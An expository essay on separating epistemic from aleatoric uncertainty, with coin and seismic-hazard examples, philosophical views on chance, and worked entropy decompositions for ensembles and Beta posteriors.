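# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty, and Whether They Can Be Separated

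## Two reasons a prediction can be uncertain

Researchers in statistics, engineering and machine learning commonly divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) comes from noise in the outcome itself and, on the usual account, remains however much anyone learns. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) comes from the predictor's ignorance, and more knowledge would remove it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the literal meanings of the two terms as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". The same forecast can reflect either kind of uncertainty, as the example of a coin shows.

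Two people each give a 50% chance that the next toss of a coin will land heads. One, the observer, has seen this coin tossed 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. The other, the newcomer, has never seen it and gives probability 1/2 to it being a fair coin, 1/4 to it having two heads, and 1/4 to it having two tails. The newcomer's probability of heads is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2.

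A single toss changes the newcomer's forecast much more than the observer's. If the coin lands heads, the newcomer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each candidate coin by that coin's chance of landing heads, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. This rules out the two-tailed coin and makes the other two equally likely, so the newcomer's forecast of heads on the next toss rises to 75%. Ten heads in a row would raise it to about 99.9%. If the observer began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one more head shifts the observer's forecast only from 50% to about 50.005%. If the newcomer instead sees a head followed by a tail, only the fair coin can have produced both, so the newcomer's forecast returns to 50%, now for the same reason as the observer's.

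### What the numbers describe

Each person announces a predictive distribution, which is a probability for every possible outcome. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this gives 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. At p = 0.9 it gives about 0.47 bits. The entropy of the final prediction, the usual measure of total uncertainty (TU), is exactly 1 bit for both the observer and the newcomer, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

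The newcomer and the observer differ in what they believe about the coin. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each candidate model and updates these with Bayes' rule after seeing data. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Here each model is a possible coin with its own chance of heads, so the learner's beliefs about the coin form a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probability distributions. The newcomer's is concentrated at chances of 0, 1/2 and 1, while the observer's is concentrated narrowly around 1/2.

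A forecast is an average over the second-order distribution, so it does not show how spread out that distribution is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of somebody who considers every bias of a coin between 0 and 1 equally probable. That person forecasts 1/2, as does somebody certain that the coin is fair. The paper describes the epistemic uncertainty as "averaged out". Attempts to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately therefore use the distribution before averaging, most often by splitting the total entropy into an average entropy and a remainder.

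In a neural network, the candidate models are different settings of the network's weights, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over millions of weights. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, approximate it with dropout. They run the same image through the network many times, switching off different random parts each time, and average the outputs. Another common approach is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as the estimate of EU. If five networks all put the chance of a tumour in a scan at 0.5, the estimated EU is low, as in the observer's case. If some put it near 0 and others near 1, their average may still be 0.5, but the estimated EU is high, which is closer to the newcomer's case.

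### Where the difference matters

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty does not matter for a single bet that somebody has to place now. A US National Research Council panel reviewing methods for earthquake risk gives the standard illustration in *Treatment of Uncertainty*. Before a coin flip, all the uncertainty is aleatoric (engineers mostly write "aleatory"). After the flip, but before anyone looks at the coin, the same amount of uncertainty remains, but it is all epistemic. A rational person should accept the same bets at both moments. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often use this argument to claim that a decision needs only a single probability, but reply that decisions are often not forced, because people can wait, decline or find out more.

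The distinction matters most clearly when collecting data. The newcomer would learn a lot from ten more tosses, and the observer almost nothing. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next, a rule that simply picks the most uncertain cases would rank the two positions equally and use half its labels on the observer's coin, where they would add almost no information. The earthquake panel saw a similar use in hazard studies, where analysts can look at how much each source of epistemic uncertainty affects the final result to help them find the information that would reduce that uncertainty at the lowest cost.

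When a model can refuse to answer, whether the source of its uncertainty matters depends on what can happen after the refusal. If a wrong answer and a refusal each carry a fixed penalty, only total uncertainty matters, and the observer and the newcomer should refuse in the same circumstances. The source starts to matter when a refusal allows a further step. A doctor who holds back a diagnosis may be able to order another test or ask a colleague, which helps only if there is something to find out. *Reliable Classification*, a 2014 paper by Senge, Bösner and colleagues that brought the distinction into machine learning, used medical diagnosis as its motivating example.

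The third use is detecting unfamiliar inputs. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as a photograph of a horse for a network that has only seen cats and dogs. Kendall and Gal open with a fatal crash in May 2016, when the perception system of a car with assisted driving mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned high uncertainty to that error. They also claim that EU can identify inputs outside the training data and that AU alone cannot. Much of the interest in EU as a safety signal is based on this claim, though Bickford Smith and colleagues list the claim among the misleading implications of the popular view.

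### From a double meaning to a formula

The distinction began with a double meaning in the word "probability", which can mean a degree of belief or how often something happens. In *The History of Emergences*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2007) shows how easily the two are confused, using a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. It might mean that the forecasters are 70% certain of rain, or that it rained on 70% of similar days in the past. It might also mean that rain will fall for 70% of the period, or that 70% of well-informed meteorologists expect it. The reading based on past days is closest to the official one, but the others have also had supporters, including some meteorologists.

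The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that probability has concerned both frequency and belief from the start. In *Duality*, a chapter of a book first published in 1975, Hacking (2006) dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook in 1657, and in 1662 the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical conclusions from records of deaths. This work dealt with dice and frequencies. In the same years, Blaise Pascal applied probabilistic reasoning to the existence of God, and the young Leibniz thought of applying numerical probabilities to legal problems, where they would measure belief. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell disputed the date in 1979, replying that the concept of evidence Hacking thought new in 1660 already appears in ancient works on rhetoric and divination. Daston notes that Hacking later acknowledged the force of this objection,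 which concerns when and why the double meaning arose, not whether it exists.

Engineers used the distinction to organise calculations. Helton (1994), in *Treatment of Uncertainty in Performance Assessments for Complex Systems*, distinguished "stochastic" uncertainty, which arises because a system can behave in many ways, from "subjective" uncertainty about the quantities used in the computation. A 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear waste repository, kept the two separate throughout. According to Helton, Martell and Tierney (2000), in *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the stochastic part covered disruptions that might occur over a regulatory period of 10,000 years, and the subjective part covered inputs that the analysts could not determine precisely. Also in 1996, the journal *Reliability Engineering and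 System Safety* published a special issue on "aleatory and epistemic uncertainty", followed in 2004 by another on epistemic uncertainty.

A later assessment, made in 2008 for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, separated the two kinds of uncertainty. The licensing rules required an estimate of the radiation dose that included "the associated uncertainties" and weighted events by their "probability of occurrence". Helton and Sallaberry (2011), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, read the first phrase as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatory. In the assessment they describe, the number of volcanic intrusions during the period was an aleatory quantity, and the yearly rate at which volcanic events would hit the repository was one of 392 epistemic quantities. The structure matches the coin example, with volcanic events in place of tosses and their rate in place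 of the coin's bias, except that nobody can repeat the period 10,000 times and count the events.

Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s. Bickford Smith and colleagues find them in a 2012 lecture by Neil Lawrence and in the paper by Senge and colleagues, but credit their wider spread to work by Yarin Gal. Gal stated in his 2016 doctoral thesis that total uncertainty is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, and in a 2017 paper he, Riashat Islam and Zoubin Ghahramani related that sum to entropy. Kendall and Gal then applied the idea to computer vision, using networks that labelled every pixel of a street scene and, in a separate task, estimated distances. In the street scenes, AU was higher along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while EU was higher where the scene was hard to interpret, such as on a footpath that the network failed to identify.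 They also found that large datasets remove most of the epistemic part, so with plenty of data it is usually more effective to model the noise.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2021 and became a standard reference. By 2024, researchers were posting nearly one preprint a day that mentioned the two kinds of uncertainty in its title or abstract, according to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review post in ICLR Blogposts.

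### Two criteria

Textbook definitions sort uncertainty by its source, which is either noise or ignorance, and by its reducibility, meaning whether more information would shrink it. Most authors state the two criteria together. *Reliable Multi-class Classification based on Pairwise Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2018), for example, equates epistemic uncertainty with the reducible kind "caused by a lack of information" and aleatoric with the irreducible kind "due to intrinsic randomness". The older engineering vocabulary also mixes them. In *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008) list "stochastic" and "irreducible" as alternative names for aleatory uncertainty, and "state of knowledge" and "reducible" for epistemic. The first name in each pair describes where the uncertainty comes from, and the second describes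 whether it can be reduced.

In simple examples the criteria agree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) give another example in *Recommendations for PSHA*, their committee's guidance on probabilistic seismic hazard analysis for US nuclear regulators and other sponsors. They ask the reader to imagine thousands of years of earthquake records for one site. With such records, epistemic uncertainty about the site would fall to nearly zero, yet the strongest shaking in the coming year would remain uncertain.

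The same committee called the division "somewhat arbitrary", because better models or further study might partly reduce some of what it classed as aleatory. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also find the second criterion "somewhat blurry", because the meaning of "reducible" is not obvious until someone specifies what information the learner may gather. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that whether an uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatory depends on the model an analyst chooses.

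Classifying uncertainty by its source and by whether it can be reduced can give different answers, as with a flipped coin that nobody has looked at. The coin has landed, so the remaining uncertainty comes from ignorance, not randomness. Whether it is reducible depends on what the person betting is allowed to do. Watching another 10,000 tosses of the same coin would not help, but lifting the hand that covers it would remove the uncertainty at once. If the two criteria always agreed, one number could measure both a predictor's ignorance and how much there is to gain from more data. Most of the disagreement over how to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and over whether anyone can, stems from the question of whether these criteria pick out the same thing.

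## Whether noise belongs to the world or to the description

The way a coin lands depends almost entirely on how it leaves the hand, even though a coin toss is the standard example of irreducible uncertainty. Someone who could measure the coin's speed, spin and height precisely enough at launch could predict nearly every toss, while someone who knows only that a toss is coming can do no better than give heads a 50% chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow for this when they say that no additional source of information can reduce the randomness of a coin flip "except Laplace's demon", an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate everything that follows.

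Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the information available. Suppose an idealised machine tosses a coin at one of 100 launch speeds, chosen at random each time. Each speed always gives the same result, and about half of the speeds give heads. A learner who records only heads or tails will settle on a forecast of about 50%, with an entropy of about 1 bit, and further tosses will not improve it. All of this uncertainty is AU. A second learner also records the launch speed and knows that each speed has a fixed result, but begins with even odds on what that result is. This learner also starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, but all of it is EU, because one toss at a given speed reveals the result for that speed. After 100 tosses, the learner will have seen about 63% of the speeds, so the uncertainty about the next toss averages 0.37 bits. After 500 tosses, it averages less than 0.01 bits.

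Both learners face the same machine but describe its tosses differently. Adding an input feature turned AU into EU, but it also increased the amount of data needed. If the machine had 10,000 speeds, the learner who records them would still have an average of 0.99 bits of uncertainty after 100 tosses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes of examples that overlap when plotted on one feature and separate when a second is added. They write that more features generally reduce AU and increase EU because the model becomes harder to fit.

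People who accept this example still disagree about what AU is. Realists hold that some noise belongs to the world, so no extra feature would remove it. Relativists hold that AU has a definite value only after someone fixes the inputs and the level of detail. Pragmatists hold that modellers use the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" to separate the uncertainties they see a way to reduce from those they don't.

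### Chance as a feature of the world

Philosophers use "chance" for a probability that the world fixes regardless of anyone's evidence, and "credence" for a person's degree of belief. David Lewis's Principal Principle connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* explains that a rational person should defer to chance as they would to an expert. Somebody who knows that a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, and knows nothing else relevant, should be 2/3 confident of heads. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness* points out what follows when the chance is unknown: credence should equal the average of the possible chances, each weighted by how probable the person thinks it is. The newcomer's first forecast for the unfamiliar coin was such an average.

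A realist about chance can use it to define both kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the chances, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the chances are. These definitions are useful only if objective chances exist.

Quantum mechanics is the strongest evidence that some noise belongs to the world. Physicists can prepare a particle so that its spin in one direction is definite. If they then measure its spin in a perpendicular direction, the theory gives each of the two possible results a probability of 0.5. Bell's theorem counts heavily against the idea that the measurement reveals a hidden value the particle already had, as measuring a coin's launch speed would. The theorem concerns pairs of particles prepared together and then separated. Experiments confirm the quantum predictions for such pairs, and no standard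 account in which each particle carries its own hidden values, unaffected by its distant partner, can reproduce them. If the standard reading of quantum mechanics is right, a learner could record any number of extra features and would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the result.

Physicists do not agree on that reading, however. In Bohmian mechanics, every particle has a definite position and the laws are deterministic, so the complete state of the world at one time allows only one future. In the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs, each in its own branch. Besides, few forecasts that people care about concern the spin of a particle. A realist who wants AU to cover coins, gases and patients needs chances at a larger scale, and has to explain how they can exist if the underlying laws are deterministic.

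Philosophers who think that objective chances can exist in a deterministic world are called compatibilists. Emery sets out their main argument in *Chance and Determinism*, using the example of a gas confined to one half of a box. When the gas is released, it fills the box. The laws of classical mechanics also permit it to stay where it is, or to shrink into a corner, if its particles start with the right positions and velocities. Nobody sees this happen, and the usual explanation is that such starting arrangements are extremely improbable. Compatibilists argue that the probability in this explanation must be objective, because what people know or believe about a gas has no effect on how it behaves.

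Opponents reply that the exact starting arrangement and the laws already explain what each gas does, without probabilities. Emery answers that scientists routinely use probabilities to explain things, so we should assume by default that they are right to do so. The opponents' explanation also makes the absence of exceptional arrangements look like a coincidence, because a list of exact starting arrangements only accounts for each box of gas separately.

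A similar argument applies to coins. The launch conditions that lead to heads and those that lead to tails are finely mixed, so within almost any ordinary range of conditions, about half lead to heads. People can therefore throw in very different ways and still get heads about half the time. This stability is a fact about coins and throws, and it would hold even if nobody were ignorant of anything. This is probably the realist's best argument outside physics.

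The main objection to chance in a deterministic world is that if a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, both heads and tails should be possible, but the laws and the complete microscopic history up to the toss allow only one of them. Compatibilists respond that both results need only be possible given the laws and the large-scale history, which leaves out the exact positions of particles. Emery presents this as a coherent alternative, and it does preserve chances for coins and gases. But these chances exist at one level of detail and disappear at a finer one, so compatibilists concede much of what the relativist claims.

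A mathematical example in the Stanford entry shows that whether a process looks random can depend entirely on the level of detail. The baker's transformation is a deterministic rule for moving a point around a square. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, then cuts off the right half and stacks it on top of the left. For almost every starting position, an observer who notes only whether the point is in the left or right half will record a sequence with the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin. Yet if the point's horizontal position is written in binary, each step deletes the first digit. Someone who knows the first ten digits can predict the next ten observations but has no information about the eleventh. The entry classes this as randomness without chance, whereas a compatibilist could say that the chance of each half is 1/2 and still make all the same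 predictions.

### Noise relative to a description

Hüllermeier and Waegeman state the relativist position formally. They define the setting of a learning problem as the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the candidate models and the probability distribution that generates the data. Within a fixed setting, AU is the uncertainty about the outcome y that remains for someone who knows the input x and the true distribution of y given x. Changing the setting may turn AU into EU or the reverse, so they conclude that neither is "absolute".

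Claims about AU can still be right or wrong once the description is fixed. If the tossing machine's results are described only as heads or tails, a forecaster who gives heads an 80% chance is wrong, and the recorded tosses will show the error. Speed is similar. It has no value until someone chooses what to measure it against, but after that a measurement can be correct or mistaken.

Earthquake engineers have worked with this relativity for decades. A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, written by a US panel, compares two models for a site in the eastern United States. The simple model treats earthquakes as striking at random, at a constant rate, anywhere in a zone. The detailed model contains an uncertain number of faults, each with an uncertain location, orientation and state of stress.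 Because so little is known about the faults, the two models give about the same total uncertainty and mean hazard (the average over all the uncertain possibilities). But the detailed model has much more EU, because it treats as unknown facts what the simple model treats as randomness.

The same trade-off appears in models that predict how strongly the ground will shake in a given earthquake. According to Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization*, the aleatory part comes mainly from physical behaviour that the model leaves out, while the epistemic part is doubt about whether the effects it includes are modelled correctly. Simple models therefore have larger aleatory variability and smaller EU than complex ones, so an analyst can lower the reported EU by choosing a simpler model, without learning anything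 new.

A narrow epistemic range may not mean that the answer is nearly settled. In *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* (2024), Liou and Abrahamson report that for highly simplified models the true hazard generally lies outside the epistemic range, although people commonly assume it lies within it. One possible explanation is that a model built from many sites describes a typical site. Its epistemic uncertainty can be small because the typical site is well studied, even though the particular site under a power station differs from it.

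Engineers usually base designs on the mean hazard, which does not depend on the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Some decisions instead use a percentile of the epistemic range, such as a hazard level that the analyst is 85% sure is not too low. The US panel objected that such decisions depend on an "essentially arbitrary choice" of how much epistemic uncertainty to include in the model. It allowed one important exception to relying on today's mean alone, when new knowledge could change the estimated hazard during a building's lifetime. The owner should take that possibility into account now, because a rise may force an expensive retrofit, while a fall brings only modest savings. That decision depends on how far the estimate may move, which is not the same as the total epistemic uncertainty.

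Anderson and Brune, in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, propose an "absolute standard" for the split and reject the view that it is up to the modeller. They argue that aleatoric uncertainty should include only what changes between ruptures of the same fault. The rock between the fault and the site and the ground under the site stay the same. Their effects repeat each time, so uncertainty about them is epistemic, even if nobody has measured them yet. Conventional analyses mix up the two kinds of uncertainty because they measure how much shaking varied between many sites in a few earthquakes, then treat that as variation over time at a single site.

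In their thought experiment, a fault always produces exactly the same earthquake, so a nearby site always shakes in the same way. Before the first earthquake, analysts might give a 10% probability that the shaking will exceed what a building can withstand. If they treat the shaking as noise drawn independently each time, they get a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, that at least one of ten earthquakes will exceed the limit. But the ten earthquakes are identical, so either all of them exceed it or none does, and the probability remains 10%.

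Real earthquakes do not repeat so exactly, but Anderson and Brune point to evidence that conventional analyses overstate the noise. A rock about 15 km from the San Andreas fault in California would topple under a horizontal acceleration of 0.3 to 0.5 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Precariously balanced rocks in the area are around 10,000 years old and have stood through numerous large earthquakes. Hazard maps nevertheless give accelerations of 1.2 to 1.6 g close to faults for an average repeat time of 2,475 years. The rocks would be expected to survive if shaking at a given site is roughly repeatable. This evidence is not conclusive, because researchers may have misjudged how easily the rocks topple, or the average shaking in a great earthquake may be weaker than they assumed.

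The proposed standard follows from asking about one site over many earthquakes, so it doesn't suit every question. An insurer with policies at thousands of scattered sites, worried about a single earthquake, could reasonably treat the unknown ground conditions at each site as noise, because much of their effect would average out across the portfolio. Anderson and Brune do show that an analyst with a definite question is not free to choose any description, because some descriptions give the wrong answer.

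### Labels as a modeller's plan

Pragmatists choose between the labels by asking whether further work could reduce the uncertainty. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller does not foresee one. They consider the division useful because it shows which uncertainties could be reduced.

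In the textbook *Structural and System Reliability*, Der Kiureghian gives the example of wind speed on the surface of a building. If engineers have only past measurements, they may treat the uncertainty in the speed as aleatory. If they use a physical model that predicts the speed from atmospheric conditions, the uncertainty becomes at least partly epistemic. Der Kiureghian also considers the depth of bedrock under a future building. A borehole would reveal the depth, but if there is no money for one, the engineer has to give a probability based on nearby boreholes or the echoes of shock waves. The depth itself is not random, and Der Kiureghian treats the probability as the engineer's degree of belief. The ordinary rules of probability are used for both kinds of uncertainty.

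Realist language remains common in the same field. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, cite the 2009 paper as seminal, yet define AU as "a property of the structure" and say that EU belongs to the observer. They also use wind as an example, but class the wind itself as aleatory and only the engineer's model of it as epistemic. They worry that engineers who mix the two kinds of uncertainty will bias their results. A pragmatist can share that worry without agreeing that wind is random in itself.

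The labels can be hard to apply even to a simple object, as an email exchange between risk analysts shows. Kaizer (2020), in *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argued that a given sensor has a true amount of aleatoric uncertainty, which an engineer can lower only by replacing the sensor. Scott Ferson objected that random error in a sensor is epistemic, because averaging repeated readings reduces it. They disagreed partly about what the analyst may do next, since Kaizer held the sensor fixed while Ferson allowed more readings from it. Ferson eventually compared separating the two kinds of uncertainty to "dividing ice from snow", and suggested that asking whether and how someone can reduce the uncertainty was more useful.

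*Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a popular version of the argument. Its author used a chatbot to write up the ideas, and moderators delisted it for breaking the site's rules on such text. The post points out that coin flips, dice, turbulence and thermal noise in sensors are all deterministic in classical physics. It argues that calling them aleatoric mistakes a model's limited resolution for a property of the universe. It accepts the word in engineering if it means "uncertainty I'm choosing to treat as irreducible at this level of description". Its sharpest point is that modellers have a motive to label something irreducible, because the label gives them permission to stop working on it.

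Commenters objected to the word "skill". One estimated that ignoring the gravitational effect of a minute shift of one electron at the edge of the visible universe would ruin a prediction of gas molecules' paths after 30 or 40 collisions. Another noted that chaotic systems magnify tiny differences, so any randomness in quantum events would spread to much larger things, possibly even a tossed coin. These are good objections to the claim that better measurement could always remove the noise. They do not affect the narrower point that calling something noise is a choice about what the model leaves unexplained.

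The pragmatic definition describes practice well, but it can't be a complete account of aleatoric uncertainty. Two engineers with different budgets might classify uncertainty about the same wind differently, and an engineer who sees no way to reduce an uncertainty may have missed one. The relativist account allows for such mistakes because it separates what the recorded inputs leave undetermined from what anyone expects to do about it. The pragmatic account explains how people choose one description over another.

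### Shared ignorance and independent noise

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a reason to keep the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" rather than work with total uncertainty alone, even if the labels depend on a choice of description. Ignorance about a common cause makes separate events statistically dependent, and an analyst who treats that ignorance as noise may miss the dependence.

Consider a backup system with three identical components, which fails only if all three fail. They come from the same production line. If the line is sound, each component fails with probability 0.001, and if it is defective, with probability 0.1. The engineers consider the two cases equally likely. Once the state of the line is given, the components fail independently of each other. The probability that any one component fails is

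0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0505.

This is the right number for a bet on a single component. For the whole system, the engineers should work out the result for each state of the line and then average:

0.5 × 0.001³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0005.

If they treat 0.0505 as independent noise in each component, they will instead multiply it by itself and get

0.0505³ ≈ 0.00013,

which understates the danger nearly fourfold.

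The difference arises because one failure is evidence that the line is defective. Before any component fails, the probability of a defective line is 0.5. After one failure, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.0505, or about 99%. The probability that the next component fails is then about 0.099 instead of 0.0505, and after two failures it is almost exactly 0.1. Multiplying 0.0505 by 0.099 and by 0.1 gives 0.0005 again. The error from assuming independence grows as backups are added. With ten components, the correct probability that all of them fail is more than 400 times the figure that independence would give.

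| Event | Shared unknown rate | Independent noise at 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|
| One given component fails | 0.0505 | 0.0505 |
| All three fail | 0.0005 | 0.00013 |
| At least one of the three fails | 0.137 | 0.144 |

In the last row, the error is in the opposite direction, as it was with the identical earthquakes. Shared ignorance makes failures cluster, so it is more common for everything to fail and also for nothing to fail. TU Delft's online textbook *System Reliability* gives the general rule that, for backups of this kind, positive dependence between the components increases the probability that the system fails.

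The calculation does not require any real chances. The 0.1 might stand for hairline cracks that a scanner would find in one component out of ten, with every failure determined in advance, and the probability of losing all three would still be 0.0005. Besides knowing that an uncertainty is epistemic, the engineers need to know which components depend on the same unknown. Suppose each component came from a different factory, and each factory was equally likely to be sound or defective, independently of the others. The engineers would be as uncertain about each component as before, and inspecting its factory would be just as informative, so an EU estimate for one component would be the same. But learning that one component had failed would no longer change the probability that the others would fail, and the probability of losing all three would be 0.00013.

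## How entropy and variance are split into two parts

Once a modeller has fixed the inputs and the candidate models, they can calculate how a forecast's uncertainty splits into two parts. Machine learning researchers mostly write the entropy of the averaged prediction as the sum of two terms. The first is the average entropy of the candidates' own predictions, which they label aleatoric uncertainty (AU). The second is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which they label epistemic uncertainty (EU).

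### The entropy identity

Take a fixed input x, and let p(y | θ) be the probability that candidate model θ gives to outcome y at that input. Each candidate has a weight w(θ), such as its posterior probability, and the weights add up to one. The final prediction is the weighted average

p̄(y) = Σ_θ w(θ) p(y | θ),

and total uncertainty is the entropy of that average:

TU = −Σ_y p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y).

To split it, first replace the p̄(y) in front of the logarithm with its definition:

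TU = −Σ_θ w(θ) Σ_y p(y | θ) log₂ p̄(y).

Then rewrite the logarithm so that it contains the candidate's own probability:

−log₂ p̄(y) = −log₂ p(y | θ) + log₂ [p(y | θ) / p̄(y)].

Substituting the second line into the first gives

TU = Σ_θ w(θ) h(θ) + Σ_θ w(θ) D(θ),

where

h(θ) = −Σ_y p(y | θ) log₂ p(y | θ) and D(θ) = Σ_y p(y | θ) log₂ [p(y | θ) / p̄(y)].

The first sum is AU, because h(θ) is the entropy that would remain for someone who knew that θ was the right model. The second sum is EU, the weighted average of D(θ) over the candidates. D(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the candidate from the average prediction. It measures how many extra bits of surprise a forecaster should expect from using the average prediction when θ is right. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the candidate and the average prediction agree on every outcome. EU is therefore zero only when every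 candidate with any weight makes the same prediction.

The newcomer from the coin example gave weight 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/4 each to a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the other two have none, so AU is 0.5 bits. The averaged forecast is 50% heads, so TU is 1 bit and EU is the remaining 0.5 bits. Averaging the divergences gives the same EU, because the fair coin's prediction matches the averaged forecast and has a divergence of 0, while the two trick coins each have a divergence of 1 bit and a weight of 1/4.

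The second sum is also the mutual information between outcome and model. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ratio in D(θ) by w(θ) gives the joint probability of θ and y divided by the product of their separate probabilities, as in the definition of mutual information. Because mutual information is symmetric, EU is both how much learning the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average, and how much seeing the outcome would reduce uncertainty about the model, on average. The newcomer's beliefs about the coin have an entropy of 1.5 bits. After one toss, whichever way it lands, two equally likely coins remain, with an entropy of 1 bit, so the reduction is again 0.5 bits.

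### Calculating the split for an ensemble

With an ensemble, each of the M models normally has weight 1/M, and the calculation takes five steps.

1. Run the input through every model and record the probabilities it gives to the classes.
2. Average these probabilities, class by class.
3. Compute the entropy of the average. This is TU.
4. Compute the entropy of each model's own probabilities, then average those M entropies. This is AU.
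5. Subtract AU from TU. The remainder is EU.

TU and AU are computed from the same predicted probabilities, but in a different order. To get TU, we average the probabilities and then take the entropy, whereas for AU we take the entropy of each prediction and then average the results.

Three ensembles, each made of two models, show the range of possible results. Each model gives a probability that a scan contains a tumour, and the average in each ensemble is 50%.

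| The two models' probabilities | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, each model's prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Its divergence from the average is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, which agrees with the subtraction. In the last row, both models are certain but contradict each other, so one correct diagnosis would reveal which was right. The EU of 1 bit in that row is the maximum for any two equally weighted models, even with a thousand classes, because learning which model is right can't provide more information than that.

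Small ensembles also tend to underestimate EU. If the models are random draws from a set of beliefs, then on average the mean of their entropies is correct but the entropy of their mean prediction is too low, because a few models will usually favor one outcome by chance. For example, if the beliefs are spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1, the exact EU is 0.28 bits, but five random draws give an average estimate of about 0.23. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that most neural network ensembles have only five to ten members because training takes so much computation. These ensembles are therefore likely to miss some of the less probable models, which affects EU in particular.

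### A coin with an unknown bias

Sometimes the split has an exact formula and needs no ensemble. Suppose a learner starts by treating every value of p, a coin's chance of heads, as equally likely. After some tosses, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution over p, with a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), where a is the number of heads plus one and b is the number of tails plus one. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss is a/n, where n = a + b.

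AU is the average of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) over this distribution, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey, derives the average with a useful trick. Multiplying the Beta density by p produces another Beta density, with a + 1 in place of a, scaled by a/n. The average of ln p under the new density has a known value, ψ(a + 1) − ψ(n + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Doing the same for tails gives

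AU = ψ(n + 1) − (a/n) ψ(a + 1) − (b/n) ψ(b + 1).

For whole numbers, ψ(m + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m minus a constant, and the constant cancels out here. When heads and tails are equal in number, all that remains is

AU = 1/(a + 1) + 1/(a + 2) + … + 1/(2a).

Before any tosses, a = 1, so AU is 1/2 nat, or 0.72 bits. TU is 1 bit, so EU is 0.28 bits. After 10 heads and 10 tails, a = 11, and AU is the sum 1/12 + 1/13 + ... + 1/22, which is 0.671 nats, or 0.97 bits. TU is still 1 bit, so EU is 0.03 bits.

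| Tosses seen | Forecast of heads | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1 head | 67% | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 50% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 10 heads | 92% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 50% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

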